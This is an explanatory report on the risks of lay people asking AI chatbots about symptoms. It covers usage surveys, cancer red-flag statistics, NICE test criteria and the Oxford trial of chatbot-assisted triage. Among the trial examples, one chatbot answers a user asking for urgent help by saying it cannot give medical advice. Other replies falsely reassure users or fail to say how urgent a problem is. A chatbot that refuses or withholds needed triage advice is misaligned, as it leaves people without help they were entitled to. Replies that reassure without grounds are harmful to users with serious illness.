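# Chatbots and symptom advice: the risks of relying on them and the interface features meant to make them safer

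## How people use chatbots to judge their symptoms

People with a new or worrying symptom increasingly describe it to a chatbot and ask what it might be and whether they need a doctor. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write fluent answers to almost any question. Most of the people asking are lay users, people without medical training who want advice about their own health or a relative's. The advice can affect how soon someone with an early cancer sees a doctor, or whether someone with a cold spends a needless night in an emergency department. Developers and researchers have tried to make bad outcomes rarer by changing the interface, for example by having the chatbot ask questions before it answers or quiz users to check that they understood.

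Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) give an example in *CARE-BENCH*, a test of the advice that chatbots give to patients. On 20 May 2026 they typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT-5.5. The chatbot began with self-care advice to lie down, sip water and eat something light. It then told the user to call 911 if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of a dozen danger signs, including chest pain, slurred speech and trouble walking. Next it listed common causes such as dehydration, anxiety and standing up too quickly. It asked only at the end whether the user felt faint or felt the room spinning, had eaten that day, and could walk steadily.

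Hua and colleagues object to the order of that reply, though nothing in it is medically far-fetched. The user's seven words are too few to choose a level of care, so in their view the reply should have opened with its questions and a brief precaution. Weakness on one side of the body would call for an ambulance, while dizziness that passed quickly after a skipped meal might need only a little self-care. As written, the reply makes a dizzy person read to the last lines to learn that the chatbot needs more information. The slash in "new/severe" also leaves unclear whether any new dizziness warrants an emergency call.

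### How many people ask, and what they ask

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. More had consulted a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%), but many search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so the share of people who read AI health advice is probably higher than 32%. Some 27% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a physical condition. Another question found that 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is more than half of the 29% who had asked AI about physical health at all. Of those who used AI for health, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

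West Health (2026) and the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025 and found a lower figure of one adult in four, or about 66 million people. The survey's earlier dates may explain part of the difference.

Company logs don't depend on what people remember and admit, as polls do. The largest published set comes from Microsoft. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 into twelve categories by purpose. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A language model summarised each one, and a separate step assigned it to a category. About 40% were for general information. Nearly one in five concerned the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or someone close to them. EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health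 for patient data and insights* breaks that share down into 11% for symptom questions and 8% for questions about conditions and their care.

The true share is probably larger, because Costa-Gomes and colleagues classed ambiguous questions as general information. Someone who asks what causes blood in urine, for example, may be curious or may have just seen some. Within the symptom category, 33% of conversations were about a new or unexpected symptom and 15% were about a recurring one. In one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user was asking for someone else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. This matters for safety because a daughter asking for her father may not know how long he has been bleeding or what medicines he takes.

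Across all its consumer products Microsoft answers more than 50 million health questions a day, according to MedCity News (2026).

### Why people turn to a chatbot

People turn to chatbots mainly for speed. In KFF's poll, 65% of users named quick or immediate information as a major reason, and 36% said they were more comfortable looking up health questions in private. Some had trouble getting care. The poll found that 19% could not afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30, and a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost. In the Gallup survey, as PBS reported, roughly two in ten had no time for an appointment, had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, or were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

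Chatbots are also available in the evening and at night, when most clinics are shut, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about personal symptoms and emotional health rose markedly during those hours. On phones, symptom questions were the second most common kind of health conversation. People use chatbots to find care as well as to avoid it. Among conversations about access to care, 43% were about finding a nearby provider, clinic or specialist.

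These benefits complicate the safety question. People with a family doctor and good insurance lose little when a chatbot ends every answer with "see a doctor," but that advice is harder to follow for people who opened the chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment or because their last one cost too much.

### From search engines and symptom checkers to chatbots

People looked up symptoms long before chatbots. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for one query, and the reader decides which page fits. Even these searches seem to have affected care. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study of an experimental symptom interviewer, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) cite research in which rises in searches for a symptom predicted falls in outpatient visits for the same complaint. This is a correlation, and it does not show whether the missing visits were needed.

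Symptom checkers, which came next, are websites and apps that take a user's symptoms and return a list of possible diagnoses, an urgency category, or both. Health chatbots of the same generation were also mostly rule-based, following scripted dialogue trees or matching what the user typed against a fixed store of knowledge (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*). Since at least 2015, researchers have audited symptom checkers with vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed right answer. The results have been poor, with diagnostic accuracy of 20% to 40% in the studies that Breda and colleagues cite.

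A chatbot with a language model accepts any wording and fits its answer to what the user has written so far in the conversation. The user can correct it, add a symptom or ask what a word means. But the change from scripted checkers also removed a useful requirement, that users work through a set of questions before getting a result. Most consumer chatbots, by default, let the user direct the conversation, and will answer seven words about dizziness as readily as a full account. A chatbot's reply is also looser than the older tool's single urgency category, and can mix home remedies, emergency warnings, explanations and questions, as the reply about dizziness did.

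In 2026 several large companies built products around this habit. In January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records and connect health apps. Amazon One Medical, the retailer's primary care business, launched Health AI the same month to answer questions, book appointments and manage medications. Anthropic also announced a consumer health product at the start of the year. Microsoft followed in March with Copilot Health, and Epic, whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, has a patient companion named Emmie. Published research lags behind these launches. Of the 286 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, all available by July 2025, 267 examined general-purpose models and only 15 examined systems built or adapted for a health task.

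### Triage and the ways it fails

*Triage* is deciding what level of care a person needs and how soon. A nurse on a telephone line triages a dizzy caller by asking about weakness, speech problems and chest pain. The *disposition* is the course of action the nurse then recommends, such as calling an ambulance, making an appointment this week, or resting at home.

*Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case needs. A chatbot would under-triage a dizzy user with sudden weakness on one side, a warning sign of stroke, if it suggested going to bed early. *Over-triage* means advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending someone to the emergency department who felt faint after skipping lunch and recovered after eating. Under-triage is more frightening, but over-triage also does harm. It wastes people's time and money, adds to crowding in emergency departments, and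 may teach users to ignore warnings. Hua and colleagues compare this to hospital staff overriding alerts when too many turn out to be pointless.

*False reassurance* occurs when a chatbot's answer leads someone to think a symptom is harmless although it needs examination. For example, a man with blood in his stool might read that haemorrhoids are a common cause, which is true, and stop worrying. Because the chatbot made no factual error, a test that only marks answers as right or wrong could miss his case. *Over-reliance* is following a chatbot's advice when it is wrong. For example, a woman who meant to call her doctor about weeks of bloating might decide not to because the chatbot blamed her diet and said she didn't need to call. Both people have what doctors call a *red-flag symptom*, which is usually harmless but needs examination because it can signal serious disease.

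### How well models diagnose with the facts in front of them

When a chatbot gives bad advice, lack of medical knowledge is no longer the obvious explanation. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's evaluation of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts working on a case. The company presented the system the same day in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

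Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) set out the method in an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into stepwise exercises. The diagnostician, human or machine, chose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, held the case file and released findings on request.

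In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the physicians worked alone and a hospital would bring in specialists for the hardest cases. An OpenAI model also outscored physicians in another 2026 study. It received emergency patients' profiles and histories and was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

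Microsoft's experiment differs from home use because its Gatekeeper has the whole case file and can supply a scan result as soon as the diagnostician asks for one. A lay user may not know that a numb hand matters, may forget a medicine or be too embarrassed to mention bleeding, and cannot order a blood test at home. Much depends on what the user reports. Breda and colleagues cite older estimates that the patient's history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses, and they point to a trial in which accuracy fell steeply once lay people had to supply the facts. Deciding where and how urgently to seek care is also a different task from naming the disease, since someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance before anybody knows the cause.

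Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and physicians will independently assess the same patients. The company has given no start date.

### The steps of a symptom conversation

A conversation with a chatbot about symptoms goes through five steps before the person sees a doctor, and the advice can go wrong at any of them.

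1. The user describes the problem, choosing what to mention and what to leave out.
2. The chatbot asks for missing details, or answers without them.
3. The chatbot judges how urgent the problem is and puts a recommendation into words.
4. The user reads some or all of the reply and comes to believe something about the symptom.
5. The user acts: calls an ambulance, books an appointment, waits, or forgets about it.

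An early mistake can undermine every later step, and a chatbot's sound judgment doesn't help a user who stops reading before reaching it. Researchers have nevertheless focused on the chatbot. Wang and colleagues found that the evidence came mainly from studies that graded chatbots' outputs or asked people about their opinions and habits. Only 149 of the 286 studies measured anything about human participants, and half of those had about 100 participants or fewer.

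The best national figure on how many people see a doctor after asking a chatbot is self-reported. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Younger adults did so less often. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked and 21% had asked but not followed up, so more than half of those who asked did not follow up. The poll doesn't distinguish those who had a cold and were right to stay at home from those who may have had a symptom that needed examination.

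## Why bleeding, weight loss and bloating are hard to judge by conversation

Rectal bleeding, unexplained weight loss and persistent bloating usually have harmless causes, but occasionally they are the first sign of cancer. Someone with haemorrhoids and someone with an early tumour may describe their bleeding in the same words. Without an examination or a test, a chatbot or a doctor on the telephone can only estimate how likely each cause is.

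A hypothetical 50-year-old office worker sometimes feels bloated and has recently noticed unexplained blood after using the toilet. A close relative has had colorectal cancer (cancer of the large bowel or rectum). The worker feels well and asks a chatbot whether diet could be causing the bloating. It could, and most people with this history do not have cancer. But at 50, the bleeding alone is enough for English guidelines to recommend a test, so the right advice depends on whether the bleeding and the worker's age come up in the conversation.

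### How common the symptoms are

For *Patterns of symptoms possibly indicative of cancer and associated help-seeking behaviour* (2020), Hannaford, Thornton and colleagues sent questionnaires to 50,000 British adults aged 50 and over, and 16,778 replied. In the previous year, 5.2% had noticed rectal bleeding or blood in their stool, and 2.0% had lost weight without explanation. About one in eight had had at least one of six red-flag symptoms, which also included difficulty swallowing and a lump in the breast.

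Bloating is far more common than bleeding or weight loss. *Predictive values of colorectal cancer alarm symptoms in the general population* (Rasmussen, Haastrup and colleagues, 2019) reports that 26.1% of 37,455 Danes surveyed, all aged 40 and over, had felt bloated in the past four weeks and 3.7% had bled. *Predictive values of upper gastrointestinal cancer alarm symptoms in the general population* (Rasmussen, Haastrup and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same survey, puts weight loss at 2.6% among those aged 45 and over. If all Danes over 40 who felt bloated asked a chatbot about it, and it told each of them to see a doctor, it would send about a quarter of that age group each month.

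### How often the cause is cancer

The *positive predictive value* of a symptom is the share of people with the symptom who have a given disease. If 1,000 people have bleeding and 30 of them have cancer, the positive predictive value of bleeding for cancer is 3%. The figure depends heavily on which people the researchers count.

In the Danish survey, 0.6% of people who reported rectal bleeding were diagnosed with colorectal cancer within a year, as were 0.2% of those with bloating. The bleeding figure is based on only eight cancers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.1%. The risks are higher among people who see a doctor about the symptom. *Predictive values for different cancers and inflammatory bowel disease* (Herbert, Rafiq and colleagues, 2021) used the records of British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) to follow 235,094 patients with rectal bleeding.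 Within a year, 3.2% of the men and 2.5% of the women were diagnosed with some kind of cancer. About 2.4% of the men and 1.8% of the women had colorectal cancer, three or four times the Danish rate.

This is probably partly because people with worse or longer-lasting symptoms are more likely to make an appointment. Herbert and colleagues warn that the risk is considerably lower among people who have the same symptoms but don't see a GP. Chatbot users probably fall between the two groups, since some are just curious and others are close to booking a visit. A chatbot that uses percentages from GP studies may therefore overstate the risk for its average user.

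Risk also climbs steeply with age:

- **Rectal bleeding.** An older British study, *Clinical features of colorectal cancer before diagnosis* (2005), put the positive predictive value for colorectal cancer at 2.4% overall and 1.4% in patients under 70.
- **Weight loss.** Nicholson, Virdee and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritising primary care patients with unexpected weight loss for cancer investigation*, found that 4.8% of 326,240 English patients had a cancer diagnosis within six months. The risk passed 3% in men from the age of 50 and in women from 60. Their paper replaces an earlier version that they retracted because a selection error had made the risk look too low.
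- **Bloating.** Rafiq, Renzi and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive value of abnormal blood tests for detecting cancer in primary care*, found cancer within a year in 2.2% of 52,321 English patients. The figure ranged from 0.3% in the age group at lowest risk to 6.7% in the highest, and was at least 3% in both sexes from the age of 60.

Researchers disagree about how strongly bloating is linked to cancer. Herbert and colleagues counted 16.5 cancers per 1,000 men who consulted about bloating, compared with an expected 14.7 per 1,000 men of the same ages in the general population. Rafiq and colleagues found at least double the general population's risk in almost every group. Some of the difference may arise because Rafiq and colleagues linked GP records to the national cancer registry, while Herbert and colleagues relied on what GPs had recorded.

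### When guidelines call for a test

In England the main guideline is *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service. The guideline generally recommends urgent investigation or referral when a patient's symptoms carry a cancer risk of 3% or more. At exactly 3%, about 32 of every 33 people investigated do not have cancer. The cut-off is a judgment about how many such negative investigations are acceptable for each early diagnosis. The 2005 study favoured 2% and noted that many would argue for less.

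The usual first step for possible bowel cancer is a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures traces of blood in a stool sample. A result of at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool leads to an urgent referral.

| Symptom | Who | What NICE recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Rectal bleeding | Aged 50 and over, if unexplained | FIT |
| Rectal bleeding | Under 50, with unexplained abdominal pain or weight loss | FIT |
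| Weight loss | Aged 50 and over, if unexplained; from 40 if there is also abdominal pain | FIT |
| Weight loss | Aged 60 and over, if unexplained and more than 5% of body weight in six months | Assessment for other signs, then urgent investigation or referral |
| Bloating | People with female reproductive organs, especially from 50, if it is persistent or frequent (particularly more than 12 times a month) | Tests for ovarian cancer, starting with a blood test from the age of 40 |

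The office worker qualifies for a FIT because of the bleeding alone. A year earlier, they would also have needed abdominal pain or weight loss, and bloating doesn't count as either. The relative's cancer may worry them most, but it is not one of the criteria for the test. If the worker is a woman, the bloating might call for ovarian cancer tests, but only if it happens more often than "now and then" suggests. To apply these rules, a chatbot needs to know the user's age and sex, how often the bloating occurs and any other symptoms.

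The guideline also has gaps. The 60-and-over rule for weight loss dates from April 2026 and covers both sexes, although Nicholson and colleagues found that men in their fifties exceed the guideline's 3% risk threshold. Those men can have a FIT, but that tests only for bowel cancer, and unexplained weight loss can also come from cancers of the lung, pancreas or stomach. NICE makes no specific recommendation for men of any age who have bloating alone. A chatbot could therefore follow the guideline perfectly and still reassure some people whose risk is above the threshold.

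### What raises or lowers the risk

Some combinations of symptoms raise the risk much more than others. In Herbert and colleagues' records, rectal bleeding with a change in bowel habit carried a risk of 7.1% in men and 5.7% in women, more than double the risk from bleeding alone. Rectal bleeding with bloating carried a risk of 3.0% in men and 2.0% in women, no higher than bleeding alone. This last comparison is based on small numbers, but it suggests that the office worker's bloating adds little to the risk. A conversation that starts with bloating and stays on diet would miss the bleeding, which matters more.

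How long a symptom lasts matters because most minor causes clear up. NICE looks for bloating that persists or keeps returning. It also treats symptoms that suggest irritable bowel syndrome as suspicious when they appear for the first time in a woman of 50 or over, because the condition rarely begins that late. Bleeding is harder to judge by duration because a tumour can bleed on and off, so a week without blood doesn't rule one out.

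Having a close relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's risk of the disease. None of these studies includes an estimate of how much it raises the risk in someone who is also bleeding, and Herbert and colleagues list family history among the factors that future work should add. The office worker's exact probability is therefore unknown, and any figure a chatbot gave to the nearest percentage point would be a guess.

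Inflammatory bowel disease, a group of long-term conditions that includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, also causes bleeding and needs prompt diagnosis. Herbert and colleagues found that it was a more likely diagnosis than cancer among patients in their thirties and forties, and that the risk of having either disease after rectal bleeding was above 3% at every age. It may be nearly true that a 35-year-old with bleeding is too young for cancer, but they still need an examination.

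The absence of a symptom is also weak evidence. *Symptoms and signs of colorectal cancer* (2021), a study in primary care, found that only 17% of patients with colorectal cancer had rectal bleeding recorded at their first consultation. None of the patients with cancer in the part of the colon furthest from the rectum had it recorded. About a third of the Danes who were later diagnosed with colorectal cancer had reported none of the ten symptoms the survey listed.

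### What only an examination or test can settle

Doctors measure how strongly a finding points to a disease with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. A finding with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability of disease, and a common rule of thumb is that a ratio of 5 or more makes a finding reliable for confirming it. The systematic review *Most bowel cancer symptoms do not indicate colorectal cancer and polyps* (2011) combined 40 studies and found a ratio of 1.9 for rectal bleeding. In a group where 5% of people have colorectal cancer, rectal bleeding raises a person's probability of having it to only about 9%.

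Most of what a user can report has a similarly modest effect. Among men with unexpected weight loss, Nicholson and colleagues calculated a ratio of 2.3 for abdominal pain and 1.4 for fatigue. For a lump in the rectum, which a doctor finds by examination, the ratio was 21. GPs had recorded such a lump in only 20 of the men, 12 of whom had cancer. Questioning would not have revealed the lump, because patients usually don't know it is there.

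Blood test results can also change the probability of cancer substantially. Rafiq and colleagues put the cancer risk of a woman in her fifties with bloating at 1.6%. The risk rose to 4% if she was anaemic, 8% if her platelet count was high and 10% if she had raised ferritin, a protein that stores iron.

Normal results are less informative. Nicholson and colleagues found that a normal result on any single blood test did not rule out cancer in people who were losing weight. NICE advises against relying on CA125, the usual blood test for ovarian cancer, in people under 40, partly because it may falsely reassure them. Even after a FIT below the cut-off, NICE tells doctors to have *safety-netting* in place, which means telling a person which changes to watch for, how long to watch, and where to go if they occur.

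### A worked example

These invented numbers show how a chatbot can be nearly always right and still miss cancers. Suppose 1,000 people with a worrying symptom consult a chatbot and 30 of them have cancer, which matches NICE's 3% threshold. The chatbot sends 90% of those 30 for examination, along with 20% of the 970 without cancer.

| | Sent for examination | Reassured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
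| Has cancer | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Does not have cancer | 194 | 776 | 970 |
| Total | 221 | 779 | 1,000 |

The chatbot reassures 779 people and is right about 776 of them, or 99.6%. The other three have cancer, so it misses one in ten of the 30 cancers. The 99.6% figure is high mostly because cancer is rare. A chatbot that reassured everybody would be right 97% of the time.

Few users would notice the errors. Almost everyone the chatbot reassures gets better or stays well, and will reasonably conclude that it gives good advice. The other three may learn of their cancer months later, and may not connect the delay with a chat they barely remember. User ratings collected at the end of a chat would miss all three cases. To find such errors, researchers would have to follow up the people the chatbot reassured, or test it on vignettes, as studies of how chatbots judge urgency have done.

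The problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. If only six of the same chatbot's 1,000 users have cancer, the Danish rate for colorectal cancer after rectal bleeding, its reassurance is right more than 99.9% of the time even though it still misses one cancer in ten.

A more cautious chatbot would miss fewer cancers but send more healthy people for tests. Rafiq and colleagues estimated this trade-off for doctors deciding which patients with bloating to refer. If doctors used blood results as well as age, sex and symptoms, they would make 63 more urgent referrals for every 1,000 patients and find three more cancers through urgent referral, or one for every 21 extra referrals.

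### Why people delayed before chatbots

Many people didn't take these symptoms to a doctor even before they could ask a chatbot. Hannaford and colleagues found that only 46% of British adults who had noticed rectal bleeding in the past year said they had contacted a GP about it, compared with 55% for unexplained weight loss and more than three-quarters for a breast lump. Almost half of those with any red-flag symptom had not contacted a GP about it, though the true share may be somewhat smaller because the researchers counted missing answers as no contact. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason, because seeing a GP in Britain is free and the people with the highest incomes were the least likely to go.

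One reason is that people put bleeding down to haemorrhoids, weight loss to stress and bloating to a heavy meal, and they are usually right. Hannaford and colleagues cite evidence that many people in Britain rarely think of cancer as a possible cause of their symptoms, even if they smoke.

Hvidberg, Pedersen and colleagues (2014), in *Cancer awareness and socio-economic position*, cite studies in which people who knew less about cancer symptoms waited longer before seeking care. In their own telephone survey of 3,000 Danes, 97% recognised a changing mole as a possible warning sign, but only 16% recognised unexplained night sweats. People with little schooling were about one and a half times as likely as the most educated to recognise fewer than nine of the eleven signs in the survey.

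Embarrassment and the fear of wasting a doctor's time are two other familiar reasons for not seeing a doctor, although neither survey's results show how many people they kept away. Rectal bleeding can cause both, because patients have to describe their bowel movements to a stranger, and perhaps undress, for something that is probably minor. A chatbot makes the first conversation easier, but the office worker would still have to hand in a stool sample.

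## What goes wrong between user and chatbot: the Oxford trial

A chatbot can apply NICE's rules to the office worker only if the worker mentions the bleeding, and the worker must then pick out the advice from the reply for it to help. Most tests of medical chatbots skip both steps, because researchers type in the complete case and grade the answer themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that included both steps by having ordinary people use the chatbots. The trial, led from the University of Oxford, compared how well chatbots judged ten medical scenarios alone with how well people judged them with a chatbot's help.

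### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

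Each scenario described an illness in everyday life and gave details of the patient's habits and medical history, some of them irrelevant. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The ten underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was ulcerative colitis, and none was a cancer.

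Participants answered two questions about each scenario:

1. **Which healthcare service do you need?** The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance.
2. **Why?** Participants named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their choice.

Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best disposition for each, and only that answer counted as correct. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. A participant's answer to the second question was correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' combined list, whatever else it included.

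### What the researchers found

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. Random guessing among the five dispositions would be right 20% of the time.

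The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a control-group success rate of at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had flagged. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a level of care.

Public accounts of the trial have blurred these two results. The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they were at naming conditions. On their project website, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots." That is fair for naming conditions, but chatbots made no measurable difference to the choice of care, which matters more for safety.

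All four groups tended to under-triage the scenarios. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives little support to the fear that chatbots will send large numbers of healthy people to emergency departments, and it doesn't show that they make under-triage worse than a web search does.

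The scoring of dispositions was strict. When the doctors recommended an ambulance, someone who chose the emergency department scored the same as someone who chose to stay at home. Across all groups, 43% of responses were correct, but this figure is a poor measure of how many wrong answers would have been dangerous.

### Where the right answers disappeared

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation. The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% can therefore be divided into cases where no relevant condition came up and cases where one did but the user left it out of their final answer.

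| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 percentage points on average, occurred because the models performed worse with what users typed than with the full scenario. The second, at least 34 points, occurred when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the user's answer didn't include one. More than half of the fall therefore came after the chatbot had produced a right answer, and better questions from the chatbot might do little to reduce that part.

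For dispositions, by contrast, the models alone chose wrongly in 44% of cases even when given every fact, so a perfect conversation would still have left many users with bad advice about where to go. Llama 3 alone was right only 48.8% of the time, and the gap between it and its users was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### What users left out

To see why the first loss occurred, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

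One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pains that lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. The researchers counted incomplete first messages, which are not the same as mistakes, but The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, attributes about half of the mistakes to "user error" of this kind. People without medical training have no reason to know that the location of a pain separates gallstones from indigestion, and a doctor would ask about it. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper that users should not have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions. Several other teams have since tested this remedy.

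The models rarely asked such questions. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 12 of the trial's 1,800 chatbot conversations with a scale designed for assessing the social skills of applicants to medical school. The models were nearly always polite. They did worst at structuring the conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. The 12 were the longest conversations from two scenarios, so they may not be typical, and some of the raters' co-authors had run the original trial.

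In one of these conversations, a user described abdominal pain so bad that they were curled up. The chatbot replied that the symptoms were "likely to be short-lived" and recommended fluids and rest, but also said to see a doctor if the symptoms persisted. The user then added that the pain had lasted for months and that they had vomited twice in the past week. The chatbot called the vomiting a cause for concern but did not acknowledge that it had changed its assessment. The user asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replied that it could not find the information.

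The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, a model wrote almost entirely about a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model answered correctly at first but added wrong suggestions after the user gave more detail. One model gave a person in Britain an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency line.

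### Two descriptions of a brain haemorrhage

In the trial's best-known example, two participants took the same haemorrhage scenario to the same model, GPT-4o. The first described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room with over-the-counter painkillers. The second described "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, along with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room or call emergency services, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

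A person with a real haemorrhage who followed the first reply could die. Bean told the *New York Times* that "very, very small words make very big differences."

Only one of the two users said that the headache had started suddenly, which is one of the main signs that separate a haemorrhage from a migraine. A doctor would also have been more alarmed by that message, so the case is partly another example of a missing detail. News reports have made the two messages sound more alike than they were. Tuoi Tre News' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that the second patient described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible".

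This doesn't excuse the first reply. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis however it starts, and GPT-4o made that connection for the other user. A nurse on a telephone line who heard the first description would have asked how quickly the headache came on, and the participant could have answered from the scenario they had read.

### What users took from the replies

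The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users then named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' judgment added very little.

Someone who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been marked correct about two-thirds of the time, because the trial did not penalize extra wrong answers. Real users scored half that. But copying the whole list would not help a worried person much, since they would still have to decide which possibility to act on.

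Another conversation that Amelung and colleagues examined shows how hard the choice could be. The user, playing a new mother who was exhausted and short of breath, first asked for urgent medical help, and the chatbot said that it could not give medical advice. After she described her symptoms, it told her they were common in angina and heart attacks. When she added that she had almost fainted and looked pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar. It no longer mentioned heart attacks and did not explain why. Anaemia fits a pale, breathless new mother well, but the chatbot listed it third and did not indicate that it was more likely than heat exhaustion. When she asked whether her situation was urgent, the chatbot advised her to seek prompt medical advice if she felt worse or remained worried.

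Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot because of its manner, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. A few successfully corrected the model. In a kidney stone scenario, for example, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user guided it to the right conclusion.

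Part of the second loss may come from how the researchers scored answers. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance of being right, and participants paid £2.25 for the whole study had little reason to write them. This could make the models look better than the people using them. It doesn't easily explain why the control group also did better than the chatbot users, since both groups had the same task and pay.

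### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on medical exam questions, which developers often cite as evidence that a model is ready for patients, with the performance of people who had used those models. They took 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The model scored higher than its users in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios users would find hard.

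An exam question contains the facts the examiner considers relevant and offers a short list of possible answers. Nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention or interpret a paragraph of advice afterwards. Those are the two steps at which users went wrong, so a model can do very well on MedQA without being tested on either.

Simulated patients seem closer to real use, but they did much better than real people. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and told it to consult one of the three models and then answer the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time.

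The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. If the simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people chose the right disposition only about 2 to 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed. A simulated patient with the whole case in its instructions is also unlikely to forget where the pain is or to withhold a symptom as a test.

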